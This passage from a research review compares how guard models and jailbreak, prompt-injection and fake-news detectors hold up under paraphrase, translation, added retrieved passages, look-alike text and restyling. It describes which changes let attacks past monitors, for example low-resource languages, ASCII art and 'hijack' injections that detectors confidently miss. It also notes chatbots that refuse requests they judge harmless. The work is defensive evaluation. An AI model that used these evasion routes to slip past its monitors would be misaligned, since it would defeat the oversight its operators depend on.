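The largest loss Achara and Chhabra show for individual comments was on Reddit, where OpenAI's service kept only 35% of its original flags after the rewriting. Some of that loss is legitimate, because when they read 100 harmful Reddit comments in rewritten form, 16 were no longer harmful. If the same proportion applies to the flagged comments, and every surviving flag was on a comment that was still harmful, the service still flagged 35 of every 84 comments that remained harmful, or 42%. But because the calculation starts from comments the service had flagged, it includes some that only just crossed the threshold, and almost any rewording would have brought those back below it.

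How often verdicts change also depends on the rewriting instruction. Achara and Chhabra asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite each comment without asking it to preserve the tone, and in their published examples it often replaced insults and swear words with milder ones. A service that scores comments for insults and profanity should flag fewer of those, so the 5.4 to 31.8 points include both errors and correct responses to politer text. The services' categories also limit what they can detect, however it is worded. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's moderation service had an F1 of 0.5 out of 100 on harmful prompts full of financial, medical and legal terms, compared with 71.1 for Llama Guard 3, though these prompts have no plain-language originals for comparison.

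### Rewording or translating only the user's request

In LinguaGuardBench, Demirkiran and Ernstberger keep the judged tool calls fixed and change only the user's request. The calls come from agents working in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office environments, and 352 of the 1,220 are unsafe. Of the 19 guards they test, 14 are general language models acting as judges, four are guard models trained specifically to judge agents, and one is a control that is not given the request.

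The table shows seven of the guard models. "Extra flips" is the rate at which a guard changes its verdict after a rewrite, minus its rate under the placebo edit, averaged over the six English rewordings or over the languages tested.

| Guard | Baseline TPR / FPR | Extra flips, English rewording | Extra flips, translation | Largest significant shift under translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.7% / 1.2% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points | None |
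| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% / 7.2% | 0.6 | 0.9 | None |
| Nemotron 3.5, 30B | 97.7% / 33.8% | 0.5 | 2.2 | FPR +5.0 (Amharic) |
| Gemma 4, 12B | 100% / 30.3% | 0.4 | 0.6 | FPR +2.8 (Amharic) |
| Nemotron Nano, 9B | 54.0% / 17.2% | 0.5 | 1.8 | TPR −7.4 (Amharic) |
| TS-Guard, 7.6B | 89.2% / 7.1% | 1.4 | 3.4 | FPR +3.6 (German) |
| ShieldAgent, 7B | 91.8% / 43.8% | 3.5 | 7.7 | FPR −7.6 (German) |

English rewording had little effect. No general model averaged more than 1.4 points of extra flips, and only two of the specialised guards, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent, exceeded that. Some single rewordings had slightly larger effects than the averages. The polite, wordy version, for example, raised the flip rate of Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, a small Nvidia model, to 2.3 points above its placebo rate. It also lowered that model's false-positive rate by 4.8 points but raised that of Qwen 3.5 9B by 3.0 points, so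 politeness did not affect the guards in a consistent direction.

The 1.4-point ceiling also depends on the threshold. A judge's combined score can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and in the main results a guard blocks a call at 0.5 or above. If guards blocked only at 1, the average for Nemotron 3 Nano 4B would rise from 1.4 to 2.7 points, and the effect of translation on Nemotron 3.5 30B would rise from 2.2 to 5.7.

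Translation changed verdicts more often, especially for small guards and languages with less training data. Demirkiran and Ernstberger chose German and French as languages with abundant training data, Turkish as an intermediate case, and Swahili and Amharic as languages with little. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters (leaving out one that blocked almost nothing), the extra flips averaged 1.5 points for French, 2.1 for German, 3.1 for Turkish, 4.2 for Swahili and 4.4 for Amharic.

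Nemotron Nano 9B had the most serious loss, with its TPR falling from 54.0% to 46.6% when the request was in Amharic. The drop was moderate, but this guard already missed almost half of the unsafe calls in English. An overall flip rate can understate such a loss, because a drop of 7.4 points among 352 unsafe calls is about 26 calls, or only 2% of the 1,220 calls in the benchmark.

Larger open models tended to make the opposite error. No guard with 12 billion parameters or more had a significant loss of TPR in any language, but several blocked more harmless calls. Nemotron 3.5 30B blocked an extra 4.7% of them when requests were in German and 5.0% when they were in Amharic. Demirkiran and Ernstberger call this a tendency because it has exceptions. TS-Guard has only 7.6 billion parameters but also blocked more harmless calls in three of the languages.

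For a few requests, the changes were much larger than these averages. When the researchers translated one request for a hotel recommendation into Turkish, the share of the request's 26 tool calls that TS-Guard blocked rose from 12% to 92%. For a request to deal with a to-do list by email, translation into Swahili cut the share that Nemotron 3.5 30B blocked from 95% to 37%. Long requests with several numbered tasks were often among the worst affected. The benchmark has only 58 different requests, so another set could give noticeably different averages.

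ShieldAgent changed its verdict after translation more often than any other guard, but by the usual measures it became more accurate. It blocked 44% of harmless calls in English and a smaller share in every other language, without a significant loss in its true positive rate (the share of harmful calls it blocked). The changes are still a problem for its operators, because ShieldAgent can allow or block the same action depending on the user's language.

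Over three runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed at most one of its 3,660 verdicts under any rewording or translation. A control version of the same model, with the user's request removed from its input, matched the full version's verdicts on the original requests in all 3,660 comparisons. On this benchmark, Gemini's verdicts evidently depend on the record of the task and the proposed call, so their stability does not show how the model would respond if someone reworded the harmful content.

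Some of the other guards may flip because the request and the agent's record are in different languages. The agent's recorded reasoning often restates the request in English, and in about 60% of the calls most of the request's content words appear somewhere in the record. Claude Sonnet 5, TS-Guard and Nemotron Nano 9B had more extra flips on those calls, which suggests that they react to the language mismatch. But Nemotron 3.5 30B and Llama 4 Maverick had more on the remaining calls, where the foreign-language request has no English counterpart. Demirkiran and Ernstberger had predicted only this second pattern and worked out the mismatch explanation after seeing the results, so that explanation needs an independent test.

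Guards can also change their verdict when harmless text is added to an otherwise unchanged request. *RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied this in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant documents and adds them to the user's prompt. It compared the verdicts of three Llama Guard models and two gpt-oss models on 6,795 harmful requests, with and without five harmless Wikipedia passages added to each. On average, adding the passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on the requests. When the guards judged a chatbot's answer instead, adding the passages to the request changed 8.4% of verdicts.

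The share of harmful requests that were missed rose by 7.3 points. Combined with the average flip rate, this means that out of every 100 harmful requests, the passages caused the average guard to miss about nine that it had caught before and to catch about two that it had missed. Llama Guard 4, the newest of the three Llama Guards, was the least stable on harmful requests, with a flip rate of 24%. Most of the guards were no more stable on 1,569 safe requests, where the average flip rate was about 14%, but these requests came from collections designed to look harmful.

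She et al. had no control condition, such as the same prompt template without any documents, so it is hard to separate the effect of the passages from that of a longer, differently arranged prompt. Their other comparisons suggest that the arrangement matters a good deal. A single passage was enough to change verdicts, and adding more had little further effect. Random passages also changed verdicts, though when judging requests, three of the five guards changed fewer verdicts with random passages than with relevant ones. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved documents helped only slightly.

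### Why the results differ so much

Pinneri and Louizos found guard models that often change their verdict when text is paraphrased, while Demirkiran and Ernstberger found guards that rarely do. This is partly because Pinneri and Louizos count flips per set of paraphrases, which gives higher rates than Demirkiran and Ernstberger's count per rewrite. Nemotron 3 Nano 4B flipped on about 5% of English rewordings, including flips that would have happened under the placebo. If the six rewordings of each request counted as one set, its rate could be as high as 31%, while the rate for the steadier Gemma 4 12B could be at most 8%. Bassani and Sanchez report both kinds of rate for typos. Each of five kinds of typo got 6–13% of harmful prompts past the larger Llama Guard 3, and at least one of the five worked for 20% of the prompts.

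The 36–75% figures also cover only answers that a guard first rated unsafe, and a rate over all answers would probably be closer to the LinguaGuardBench figures. But for an operator worried about missed harm, the rate among harmful texts is the relevant one, even if the overall rate is low.

But the counting method can't be the whole explanation. Bassani and Sanchez counted each veiled prompt once and measured misses directly, and both sizes of Llama Guard 3 still lost 31 points of TPR. The more important difference is what the researchers reworded. LinguaGuardBench always keeps the unsafe tool call in its original form, so a guard can reach the right verdict without reading the request, as Gemini does. In the texts used by Pinneri and Louizos and by Bassani and Sanchez, the rewriting changes the words the guard has to judge, leaving it no fixed evidence.

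Newer models may also explain some of the difference, but the evidence is weak. The guards in LinguaGuardBench are mostly from 2026, while Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and the tested ShieldGemma models date from 2024. Newer general models may well be better at recognising the same meaning in different words. However, even the small and relatively inaccurate models in LinguaGuardBench were stable under English rewording, which suggests that the stability is due more to the test's design than to the guards' quality. In the experiment by She and colleagues, the newest Llama Guard also had the highest flip rate on harmful requests. None of these studies tests the 2026 models on reworded harmful text.

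### Summaries and translations of harmful text

None of these studies tests guard models on summaries of harmful text. The closest test is the "terse" condition in LinguaGuardBench, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash shortened the user's request. The terse requests caused at most 1.8 points of extra flips among the general models, but 2.6 points for AgentDoG and 5.1 for ShieldAgent, two of the specialised guards.

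The terse condition also produced the only significant drop in TPR under any English rewording, 1.3 points for gpt-oss-120b. With more than 100 combinations of guard and rewording, one such result could easily occur by chance, and this model changed many of its verdicts even under the placebo.

These small effects are weak evidence about how guards handle summaries. The shortened requests had to keep every name, date and amount and be at least 40% as long as the originals, whereas a summary of a long document is usually much shorter and omits most details. More importantly, the guard still received the full unsafe tool call. A guard whose verdict doesn't depend on the length of a request could still miss harmful instructions condensed into three sentences.

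The evidence on translation has a similar gap. LinguaGuardBench translates requests, and Achara and Chhabra translate single sentences into another language and back into English, so neither shows how well a guard recognises harmful text in another language. Demirkiran and Ernstberger cite earlier research in which harmful prompts in rare languages got past GPT-4's safeguards, but it tested the model's own refusals, and a separate guard might do better or worse.

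## Do jailbreak and prompt-injection detectors recognise the attack or its usual wording?

An attack detector trained on known attacks can learn just the phrases and layouts those attacks share. It will then miss attacks that are worded differently and flag harmless text that uses the familiar phrases. Several recent benchmarks test for both errors, and most of the dedicated detectors they cover make at least one.

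### Plain harmful questions and harmless questions in disguise

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) introduced BELLS, a benchmark that separately varies how harmful a question is (benign, borderline or harmful) and whether the user asks it directly or inside a jailbreak. It has 330 direct questions at each level of harm, and the harmful ones cover 11 categories with about 30 questions each. More than 5,000 jailbreak versions encode the question, wrap it in a story or role, or come from an automated attacker.

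The main tests took place in January and February 2025, so the results apply to an earlier generation of products. The table shows the share of direct harmful questions that each system flagged in its worst and best categories. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are general language models that Mariaccia and colleagues prompted to answer 1 for harmful or 0 for benign.

| System | Worst category | Best category | Categories at 0% |
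|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 0% | 3% | 9 of 11 |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 20% | 6 of 11 |
| LangKit | 0% | 53% | 1 of 11 |
| Lakera Guard | 43% | 90% | None |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43% | 87% | None |
| NeMo (runs on GPT-3.5) | 27% | 100% | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20% | 100% | None |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 100% | None |

A detector that flags none of the 30 questions in a category could still have a true detection rate of up to about 12%. But across all categories, LLM Guard flagged only two of roughly 330 harmful questions, and neither it nor Prompt Guard flagged any about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

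Both detectors did much better when the same kinds of question came inside a jailbreak. LLM Guard apparently caught about 80% of these and Prompt Guard about 55%. (The columns for direct and jailbreak questions seem to be swapped in the paper's summary table, because its figures match the category results only when the columns are exchanged.) According to the BELLS team's forum post, also called *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, LLM Guard did well on elaborate attacks but caught none of the questions in simple encodings.

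The post also reports that most of the dedicated detectors wrongly flagged harmless questions, such as a request for a hot chocolate recipe, when they were placed in jailbreak templates. The post says these detectors flagged "all" questions in such templates, which must be an exaggeration, since LLM Guard and Prompt Guard missed between a fifth and almost half of the harmful ones. Still, the template evidently affected these detectors' results more than the question inside it did.

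The benchmark's overall score does not penalise this error:

$$\text{BELLS score} = \tfrac14\,\text{TPR}_{\text{jailbreak}} + \tfrac14\,\text{TPR}_{\text{direct}} + \tfrac12\,(1 - \text{FPR}_{\text{direct}}).$$

The score counts false alarms only on direct questions, because Mariaccia and colleagues think it is ambiguous whether a detector should flag a harmless question in a jailbreak. LLM Guard therefore gets full marks for avoiding false alarms and an overall score of 0.70. A detector that never flagged anything would score 0.5.

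### Are general language models better judges?

All six general models in BELLS scored higher than any of the five dedicated products tested in full. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.926. The best dedicated product, NeMo, scored 0.820 and is itself an older general model with an elaborate prompt. Mariaccia and colleagues call this the "bitter lesson" of misuse detection, after the observation in AI research that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones.

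The lead is less consistent than the ranking suggests. Mistral Large, the weakest of the general models, beat NeMo by only 0.005, far less than the margin of error on either score. GPT-4 may also have had an advantage because it produced the first labels for the questions, as the paper acknowledges. Of the requests for expert advice that the benchmark counts as harmful, the general models flagged at most 30%, compared with 47% for Llama Guard 4, possibly because their criteria for harm don't cover such requests.

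One commenter on the forum post argued that cost is the main obstacle, because a company has to check every query and having a model monitor itself roughly doubles the computing bill. The authors replied that a smaller model could monitor a larger one for perhaps 10% extra, but they had not tested this. The commenter also suspected that prompted models flag too many innocent requests and that the benchmark's harmless questions were too innocent to show it. The published examples, such as what to do about a snake bite and whether the chatbot likes going to the cinema, support this criticism.

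Prompt Guard is a detector of jailbreaks and injections, so it is arguably unfair to fault it for missing a plainly worded question about bombs. The authors responded that a real filter must handle every kind of misuse, and that developers should state clearly what their products cover. Another commenter defended template detectors, arguing that ordinary users don't write jailbreaks, so if a chatbot already refuses plain harmful requests, a detector that blocks every jailbreak does little damage and some good. The authors answered that fiction writers use elaborate framings for harmless purposes.

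The commenter's argument also depends on the chatbot refusing plain requests, which BELLS gives reason to doubt. On about 30% of prompts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet either answered a question that it classed as harmful when asked to judge it, or refused one that it classed as harmless. Mistral Large did this on over 50% of prompts.

The general models' lead may not be due only to their size. Another commenter, who co-wrote STACK, a study of layered defences, reported a similar result for general models about as large as the guard models. Given a few examples in the prompt, these models did significantly better than the guard models, even after adjusting for false positives.

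*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a follow-up benchmark with one of the same authors, addresses several of these objections, and its results no longer support a general rule. It tested 33 systems and measured speed and cost as well as errors. It ran the specialised systems only on the tasks they were designed for, and included harmless requests in jailbreak form when computing the FPR.

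- **Harmful subject matter.** The leading guard model, Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode, flagged 94.9% of harmful prompts and no harmless ones. The general model gpt-oss-120b flagged 93.5% and 0.3%, which is not significantly different. The specialised systems were typically about five times faster.
- **Jailbreaks.** General models had a clear advantage. Their median FPR on harmless requests in jailbreak form was 14.2%, compared with 50.4% for the dedicated detectors. Lakera Guard caught the most attacks, 95.3%, but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% and flagged 12.5%.
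- **Prompt injections.** Two dedicated detectors led. PIGuard caught 92.1% with an FPR of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%.

The result for prompt injections may be unfair to the general models, because Waibl and colleagues asked them whether a text was harmful, not whether it contained an injection. The result for jailbreaks depends on how one labels a harmless request inside a jailbreak. Waibl and colleagues label it harmless, so flagging it counts as a false alarm. An operator who wants to block every jailbreak attempt would count many of the false alarms as correct.

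Dedicated detectors are also still faster and cheaper. On the jailbreak task, the median general model took 37 times as long as the median dedicated detector, though part of that is network time, and the closed frontier models cost 10 to 100 times as much.

General models also miss harmful requests in some forms. When the words of a request were drawn in keyboard characters (ASCII art), the median general model flagged 10.1% of the harmful requests. The median dedicated detector flagged 43.1%, but the two that caught most of these attacks also flagged most of the harmless pictures. Newer general models mainly reduce false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had a false-positive rate of 14.4% on the jailbreak sets, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, and caught almost the same share of attacks.

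### Leaving out a whole dataset

Many developers evaluate attack detectors by pooling several public datasets, training on most of the examples and testing on the rest. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how much this can overstate a detector's performance. Fomin pooled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts and trained probes on the activations of four language models. He then compared the usual random split with a stricter test, in which he trained on all but one dataset and tested on the one left out.

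For the probe on Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912, which means the chance of a random harmless prompt scoring above a random malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across the four models, the AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points, with the largest drop for the smallest model.

The random split makes it easy for a probe to score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so a probe that recognises an email from the Enron archive can classify it as harmless regardless of its content. The activations contain this information, since a second classifier used them to identify the source dataset 89% of the time.

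Whether the probes relied on it is harder to establish. Fomin identified 14 features that looked like shortcuts to the source and removed them, but AUROC changed by only 0.1 points. He suggests other features made up for the loss, and does not claim that shortcuts caused the gap. Seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its data sources didn't close the gap either.

Besides different wording, a left-out dataset may have different topics, other kinds of attack and another definition of "malicious", so the drop can't be attributed to paraphrasing alone. It does show that success on one dataset is a poor guide to success on a similar one. The Llama probe flagged 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench when each was left out, though both consist of harmful requests. It also caught 99% of the injections in InjecAgent, which appear in the outputs of an agent's tools, while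 the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

Fomin also tested two released detectors, from ProtectAI and Deepset. Both are DeBERTa-v3 encoders fine-tuned to detect prompt injections. The table compares their TPR for each kind of text with that of the Llama probe on left-out datasets. Indirect injections are instructions planted in content that the model reads, such as an email.

| Detector | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Attempts to extract a password | FPR |
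|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0% | 73.6% | 8.0% | 100% | 4.2% |
| Deepset v2 | 99.8% | 96.6% | Over 99.9% | 100% | 82.4% |
| Fomin's probe | 67% | 68% | 68% | 79% | 6.5% |

The two detectors fail in opposite ways. ProtectAI's caught 0% of harmful requests, which is defensible because a harmful request is not an injection, but it also caught only 8% of indirect injections, which it was made to detect. Deepset's caught nearly everything, but it also flagged more than four in five harmless prompts, so a flag from it is weak evidence of an attack. Deepset's had the higher TPR and ProtectAI's the lower FPR, so either measure alone would be misleading. Fomin used the detectors' own thresholds and turned conversations into plain text with speaker labels. Other thresholds or a more familiar format might have given less extreme results.

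An LLM judge's verdicts depend on the wording of its instructions as well as on the text it judges. Fomin had Llama 3.1 8B judge the same 10,054 texts, a mix of indirect injections and harmless material, with each of four prompts.

| Instruction to the judge | TPR on indirect injections | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question, no examples | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Mentions indirect injection by name | 23.5% | 0.5% |
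| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Casts the judge as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Some of this variation has the same effect as moving a threshold. But naming the attack improved both rates, so better instructions can also make the judge more accurate.

The 93% is much less impressive because, with the security-analyst prompt, the judge also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails from BIPIA, a benchmark that supplied many of the injections. The judge was probably reacting more to emails in general than to the instructions planted in them.

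Other prompts did not significantly improve Kramár and colleagues' LLM judge, so the choice of prompt may matter less for other models and tasks. Still, if a comparison between a detector and an LLM judge uses only one prompt, the result may reflect that prompt more than LLM judges in general.

### Harmless look-alikes

In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied cascades in which a probe screens each tool output an agent reads. Their agents ran on six open models and worked in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications.

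The usual test compares the moment just after an agent reads an injection with other moments in the same attacked runs. The other moments come earlier or later in the conversation, usually when the agent has read less text. A baseline that used only seven numbers about position and length, and none of the content, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. The standard probes were barely better, at 0.97 to 1.00.

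Kale and Vishwanath therefore built test cases that differ from a real attack only in what the tool output contains. A clean twin is the same point in the same task without the injection. A look-alike keeps the attack's formatting but replaces the malicious request with a harmless notice, such as news of a rescheduled meeting. They also tested harmless instructions addressed to human readers and malicious requests without special formatting.

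They then retrained their classifier, adding clean runs and look-alikes as harmless examples and plainly written attacks as harmful ones. The table shows the median share of each kind of text that the classifier flagged at a threshold of 0.5, before and after retraining. The first figure in each cell is for applications the classifier had seen in training, and the second is for new ones.

| Text | Should it be flagged? | Standard training data | After retraining |
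|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without special formatting | Yes | 97% / 89% | 96% / 58% |
| Clean twin | No | 59% / 39% | 17% / 6% |
| Look-alike in the main template | No | 95% / 81% | 11% / 10% |
| Look-alike in two other templates | No | 92% / 69% | 49% / 21% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | No | 81% / 58% | 33% / 15% |

The classifier trained on standard data flagged nearly every look-alike in familiar applications. A probe trained with a method from earlier research did slightly worse. In the main template, it flagged 98% of look-alikes in familiar applications and 94% in new ones.

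Retraining removed most of these false alarms, but the improvement was largest for the template that supplied the look-alikes for training. The classifier still flagged almost half of the look-alikes in two other templates, which it had seen only in attacks. Of the two main additions to the training data, the look-alikes reduced false alarms more. When Kale and Vishwanath added only clean twins in seen applications, the classifier still flagged 89% of look-alikes, compared with 12% when they added only look-alikes.

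With fewer false alarms, the cascade runs fewer second checks. If 1% of tool outputs contain attacks, the original classifier would send 211,000 of every million outputs in seen applications for a second check, and the retrained one would send 74,000.

However, after retraining, the classifier flagged only 58% of plainly written attacks in new applications, down from 89%. Part of this drop is a threshold problem, because the retrained classifier gave lower scores to everything in new applications but ranked the plain attacks above their clean counterparts slightly better than before (an AUROC of 0.85, up from 0.82).

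Whether retraining improves detection depends on how the threshold is set. If the threshold allows alarms on 1% of normal outputs in the training applications, the retrained classifier catches 82% of the attacks that fooled the agent in new applications, up from 69% before retraining. If it allows alarms on 1% of normal outputs in the new application itself, retraining lowers the catch rate from 82% to 74%.

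A filter that only counted words and word pairs in the latest tool output flagged 81% of look-alikes in seen applications when trained on standard data. After the same retraining, it flagged 4%, fewer than the probe did, and it distinguished formatted attacks from clean twins at least as well as the probe.

The filter was worse than the retrained probe at recognising attacks without the formatting. It caught 85% of them in seen applications and none in new ones at the default threshold, while the probe caught 96% and 58%. The filter's thresholds also transferred badly. It caught only 38% of the successful attacks in new applications with the threshold from the training applications, but 87%, more than the probe, with a threshold set on the new application's own traffic.

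The filter's success probably depends on the benchmark, where every attack uses one of six templates and the same templates appear in the new applications. In those applications the filter's AUROC against clean twins was 0.99 for formatted attacks but 0.78 for plain ones, which suggests it was still relying mostly on the words of the template. In seen applications the attackers' account numbers and email addresses also recur, which could help both the probe and the filter. Nobody reworded the templates in this study, so it can't show how well either would detect an attack in an unfamiliar style.

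### Confident misses

A missed attack does less damage if the detector gave it an uncertain score, since a system could send such texts to a second check. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) examined the scores that ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 gave to attacks they missed. It set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless standalone prompts and used the same threshold in all the other tests.

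The detectors missed 1–14% of jailbreaks, which resemble the material such detectors are designed to catch. But they missed 69–97% of "hijack" injections, planted instructions that change what the model does without mentioning anything harmful, such as by making it answer in another language.

To measure how confident the misses were, Biswas averaged the probability of safety that a detector gave to the attacks it missed. If $M$ is the set of missed attacks and $p_i$ is the attack score of text $i$, this "severity" is

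$$S = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} (1 - p_i).$$

Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it. This is largely because the thresholds were so low, between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack has to score below the threshold, so severity could not have been lower than 0.972. Biswas acknowledges this and reports that the missed attacks scored only 0.001 to 0.007 on average, well below most of the thresholds. The misses were therefore confident, but the narrow range of severity does not by itself show that confidence stays constant across attacks.

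In a cascade like that of Kramár and colleagues, a planted instruction with a score of 0.005 would be treated as clearly harmless and never reach the judge. The usual calibration figures can look good despite such errors. In the test with harmful instructions planted in documents, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had an expected calibration error of 0.06 overall but 0.91 on the attacks alone. The test contained 778 harmless documents and only 60 attacks, so the harmless ones dominated the average.

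Another experiment suggests why the detectors missed the hijack injections. Biswas gave them the same innocuously worded instructions, either alone or planted in a document. A detector that recognised injections would score the planted version higher, because planting the instruction makes it an attack. ProtectAI's average score instead fell from 0.52 for the instructions alone to 0.07 for the planted versions, and both Prompt Guard models averaged 0.05 or less in either case.

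A better threshold would not fix these three detectors. Even with thresholds set on the harmless documents themselves, they missed 68–100% of the planted instructions at an FPR of 1%. A new threshold might help Qwen2.5 7B, a general model used as a judge, catch many of the hijack injections it missed. It missed 80.5% of them at its original threshold, but its AUROC on them was 0.91, compared with 0.42 to 0.63 for the dedicated detectors, so it could separate most of these attacks from harmless documents.

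Biswas also tried the missed injections on two small open models with no other defence, and about four in ten succeeded. For ProtectAI and the larger Prompt Guard, missed injections succeeded about as often as the ones they caught, so these detectors were not just missing ineffective attacks. However, rewrites that lowered the detectors' scores also made the injections less effective, so counting every rewritten attack that passes a detector as a success overstates the danger.

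## What happens to detectors of fake news and machine-written text when the style changes?

The effect of a style change is clearest in detectors of fake news and machine-written text, because style is a large part of what they learn. A fake-news detector that can't check an article's claims learns whatever separates the articles labelled fake from those labelled real, and the fake ones are often more sensational. A machine-text detector's only evidence is the way a text is written. Restyling lowered the scores of some of these detectors by only a few points and made others worse than guessing.

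### Sober fake news and sensational real news

In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) tested 13 detectors on three datasets: PolitiFact (politics), GossipCop (celebrity gossip) and Labeled Unreliable News (LUN, mostly politics). LUN's fake articles are an equal mix of satire, hoaxes and propaganda. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to rewrite the fake test articles in the style of a mainstream news outlet and the real ones in the style of a tabloid, so a detector that relied on style would misclassify both.

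The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for fake and real articles, before and after the rewriting. SAFE is a small neural network built to detect fake news. BERT and RoBERTa are fine-tuned encoders, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were only prompted. SheepDog is Wu and colleagues' own detector.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 79.9 → 71.1 | 70.6 → 67.7 | 79.5 → 66.3 |
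| BERT | 85.0 → 72.3 | 74.5 → 69.0 | 81.0 → 56.4 |
| RoBERTa | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.6 → 42.1 | 56.3 → 39.6 | 80.0 → 59.6 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |
| SheepDog | 88.4 → 81.0 | 75.8 → 74.5 | 93.0 → 85.6 |

The paper's headline figure, a 38% fall in F1, is Llama 2's result on LUN. This is a fall of 38 percentage points, more than half of the original score. With equal numbers of real and fake articles, a detector that called everything fake would score 33.3, so Llama 2's 32.6 could mean it gave nearly every article the same label or got most articles of both kinds wrong.

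The losses depended heavily on the dataset. Six fine-tuned language models lost 3–6 points on GossipCop, 10–13 on PolitiFact and 21–32 on LUN. Wu and colleagues attribute the large losses on LUN to its labels, since satire, hoaxes and propaganda each have a distinctive style that a detector can learn without learning anything about the claims. SAFE and another small network lost less on LUN than the fine-tuned language models, perhaps because larger models learn such styles better.

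Real news in tabloid style contributed a good deal to these losses, so the 38 points don't measure only the effect of disguising fake news. Wu and colleagues repeated the test with a second tabloid and a second mainstream outlet. When they changed only the tabloid, RoBERTa's F1 on LUN rose from 52.5 to 68.3. When they changed only the mainstream outlet, F1 moved by about one point. The fake articles were the same for both tabloids, so the 16-point difference comes entirely from real articles, and false alarms must explain roughly half or more of RoBERTa's 30-point loss. An operator therefore can't work out from the F1 figures how much more fake news would get through.

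SheepDog is RoBERTa with a different training method. GPT-3.5 rewrites each training article once in a sober tone and once in a sensational one, and the training penalises the detector for giving the versions different verdicts. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}} = \tfrac12\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde y_R, \tilde y) + \mathrm{KL}(\tilde y_F, \tilde y)\big],$$

where $\tilde y$, $\tilde y_R$ and $\tilde y_F$ are the predictions for the original, the sober version and the sensational version, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two predictions are. SheepDog also learns to predict reasons for calling an article fake, such as a lack of credible sources.

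On the restyled LUN articles, SheepDog scored 85.6. It scored 53.3 without the rewrites in training, barely above ordinary RoBERTa, and 84.8 without the reasons, so almost all of the improvement came from the rewrites. This suggests that the articles contain other cues that RoBERTa can learn once style stops being useful. But GPT-3.5 wrote both the training and the test rewrites, and both used sober or sensational styles, so the result doesn't show how SheepDog would handle a kind of style change it hadn't seen in training.

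### Calibration under neutral and sensational rewriting

Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, used the same datasets and rewrites to test whether a model at least becomes less confident when a style change misleads it. They prompted three open models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) to classify each article as real or fake, without training them for the task. Their main measure was expected calibration error (ECE), the gap between confidence and accuracy.

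They looked separately at the four tones that GPT-3.5 used for the SheepDog training articles. Each range in the table covers the three models. "Strongest attack" means the most damaging combination of mainstream and tabloid imitation.

| Dataset | Accuracy, original articles | Accuracy, strongest attack | Change in ECE, objective and neutral tones | Change in ECE, sensational and emotional tones |
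|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 74–77% | 32–37% | +0.027 to +0.064 | +0.247 to +0.355 |
| LUN | 77–89% | 37–41% | −0.016 to +0.100 | +0.262 to +0.404 |
| GossipCop | 59–62% | 31–36% | −0.026 to +0.018 | +0.216 to +0.302 |

Objective and neutral rewrites changed expected calibration error (ECE) by −0.03 to +0.10, while sensational and emotional rewrites raised it by 0.22 to 0.40. The ranges don't overlap in any of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The PolitiFact test set has only 90 articles, so accuracies on it are imprecise, but the same pattern appears in the two larger datasets.

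Singh and colleagues looked for the source of this confidence with the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state at each layer into the answer it would give if processing stopped there. On original articles, the answer emerged about two-thirds of the way through the network. The models then became overconfident, and the last layers corrected most of this. On LUN, Llama 3 finished with 87% accuracy and an ECE of only 0.016. On the articles restyled to mislead, this correction failed, and confidence on LUN stayed near 0.95 while accuracy was at or below chance. An operator who sends only uncertain cases to a human reviewer would therefore miss many of these errors.

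The sensational rewrites probably caused more false alarms than misses. Singh and colleagues applied each tone to both real and fake articles, and suggest that the sensational versions all read like fake news. Their accuracy figures fit this explanation well. A model that labeled every article fake would be right half the time, which is 56–85% of these models' accuracy on the original articles. Their accuracy on the sensational and emotional rewrites was 58–83% of the original.

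The below-chance results in the strongest attack look more like fake news getting through, but they don't prove it either. When real and fake articles are equally common,

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac12\,(\text{TPR} + 1 - \text{FPR}).$$

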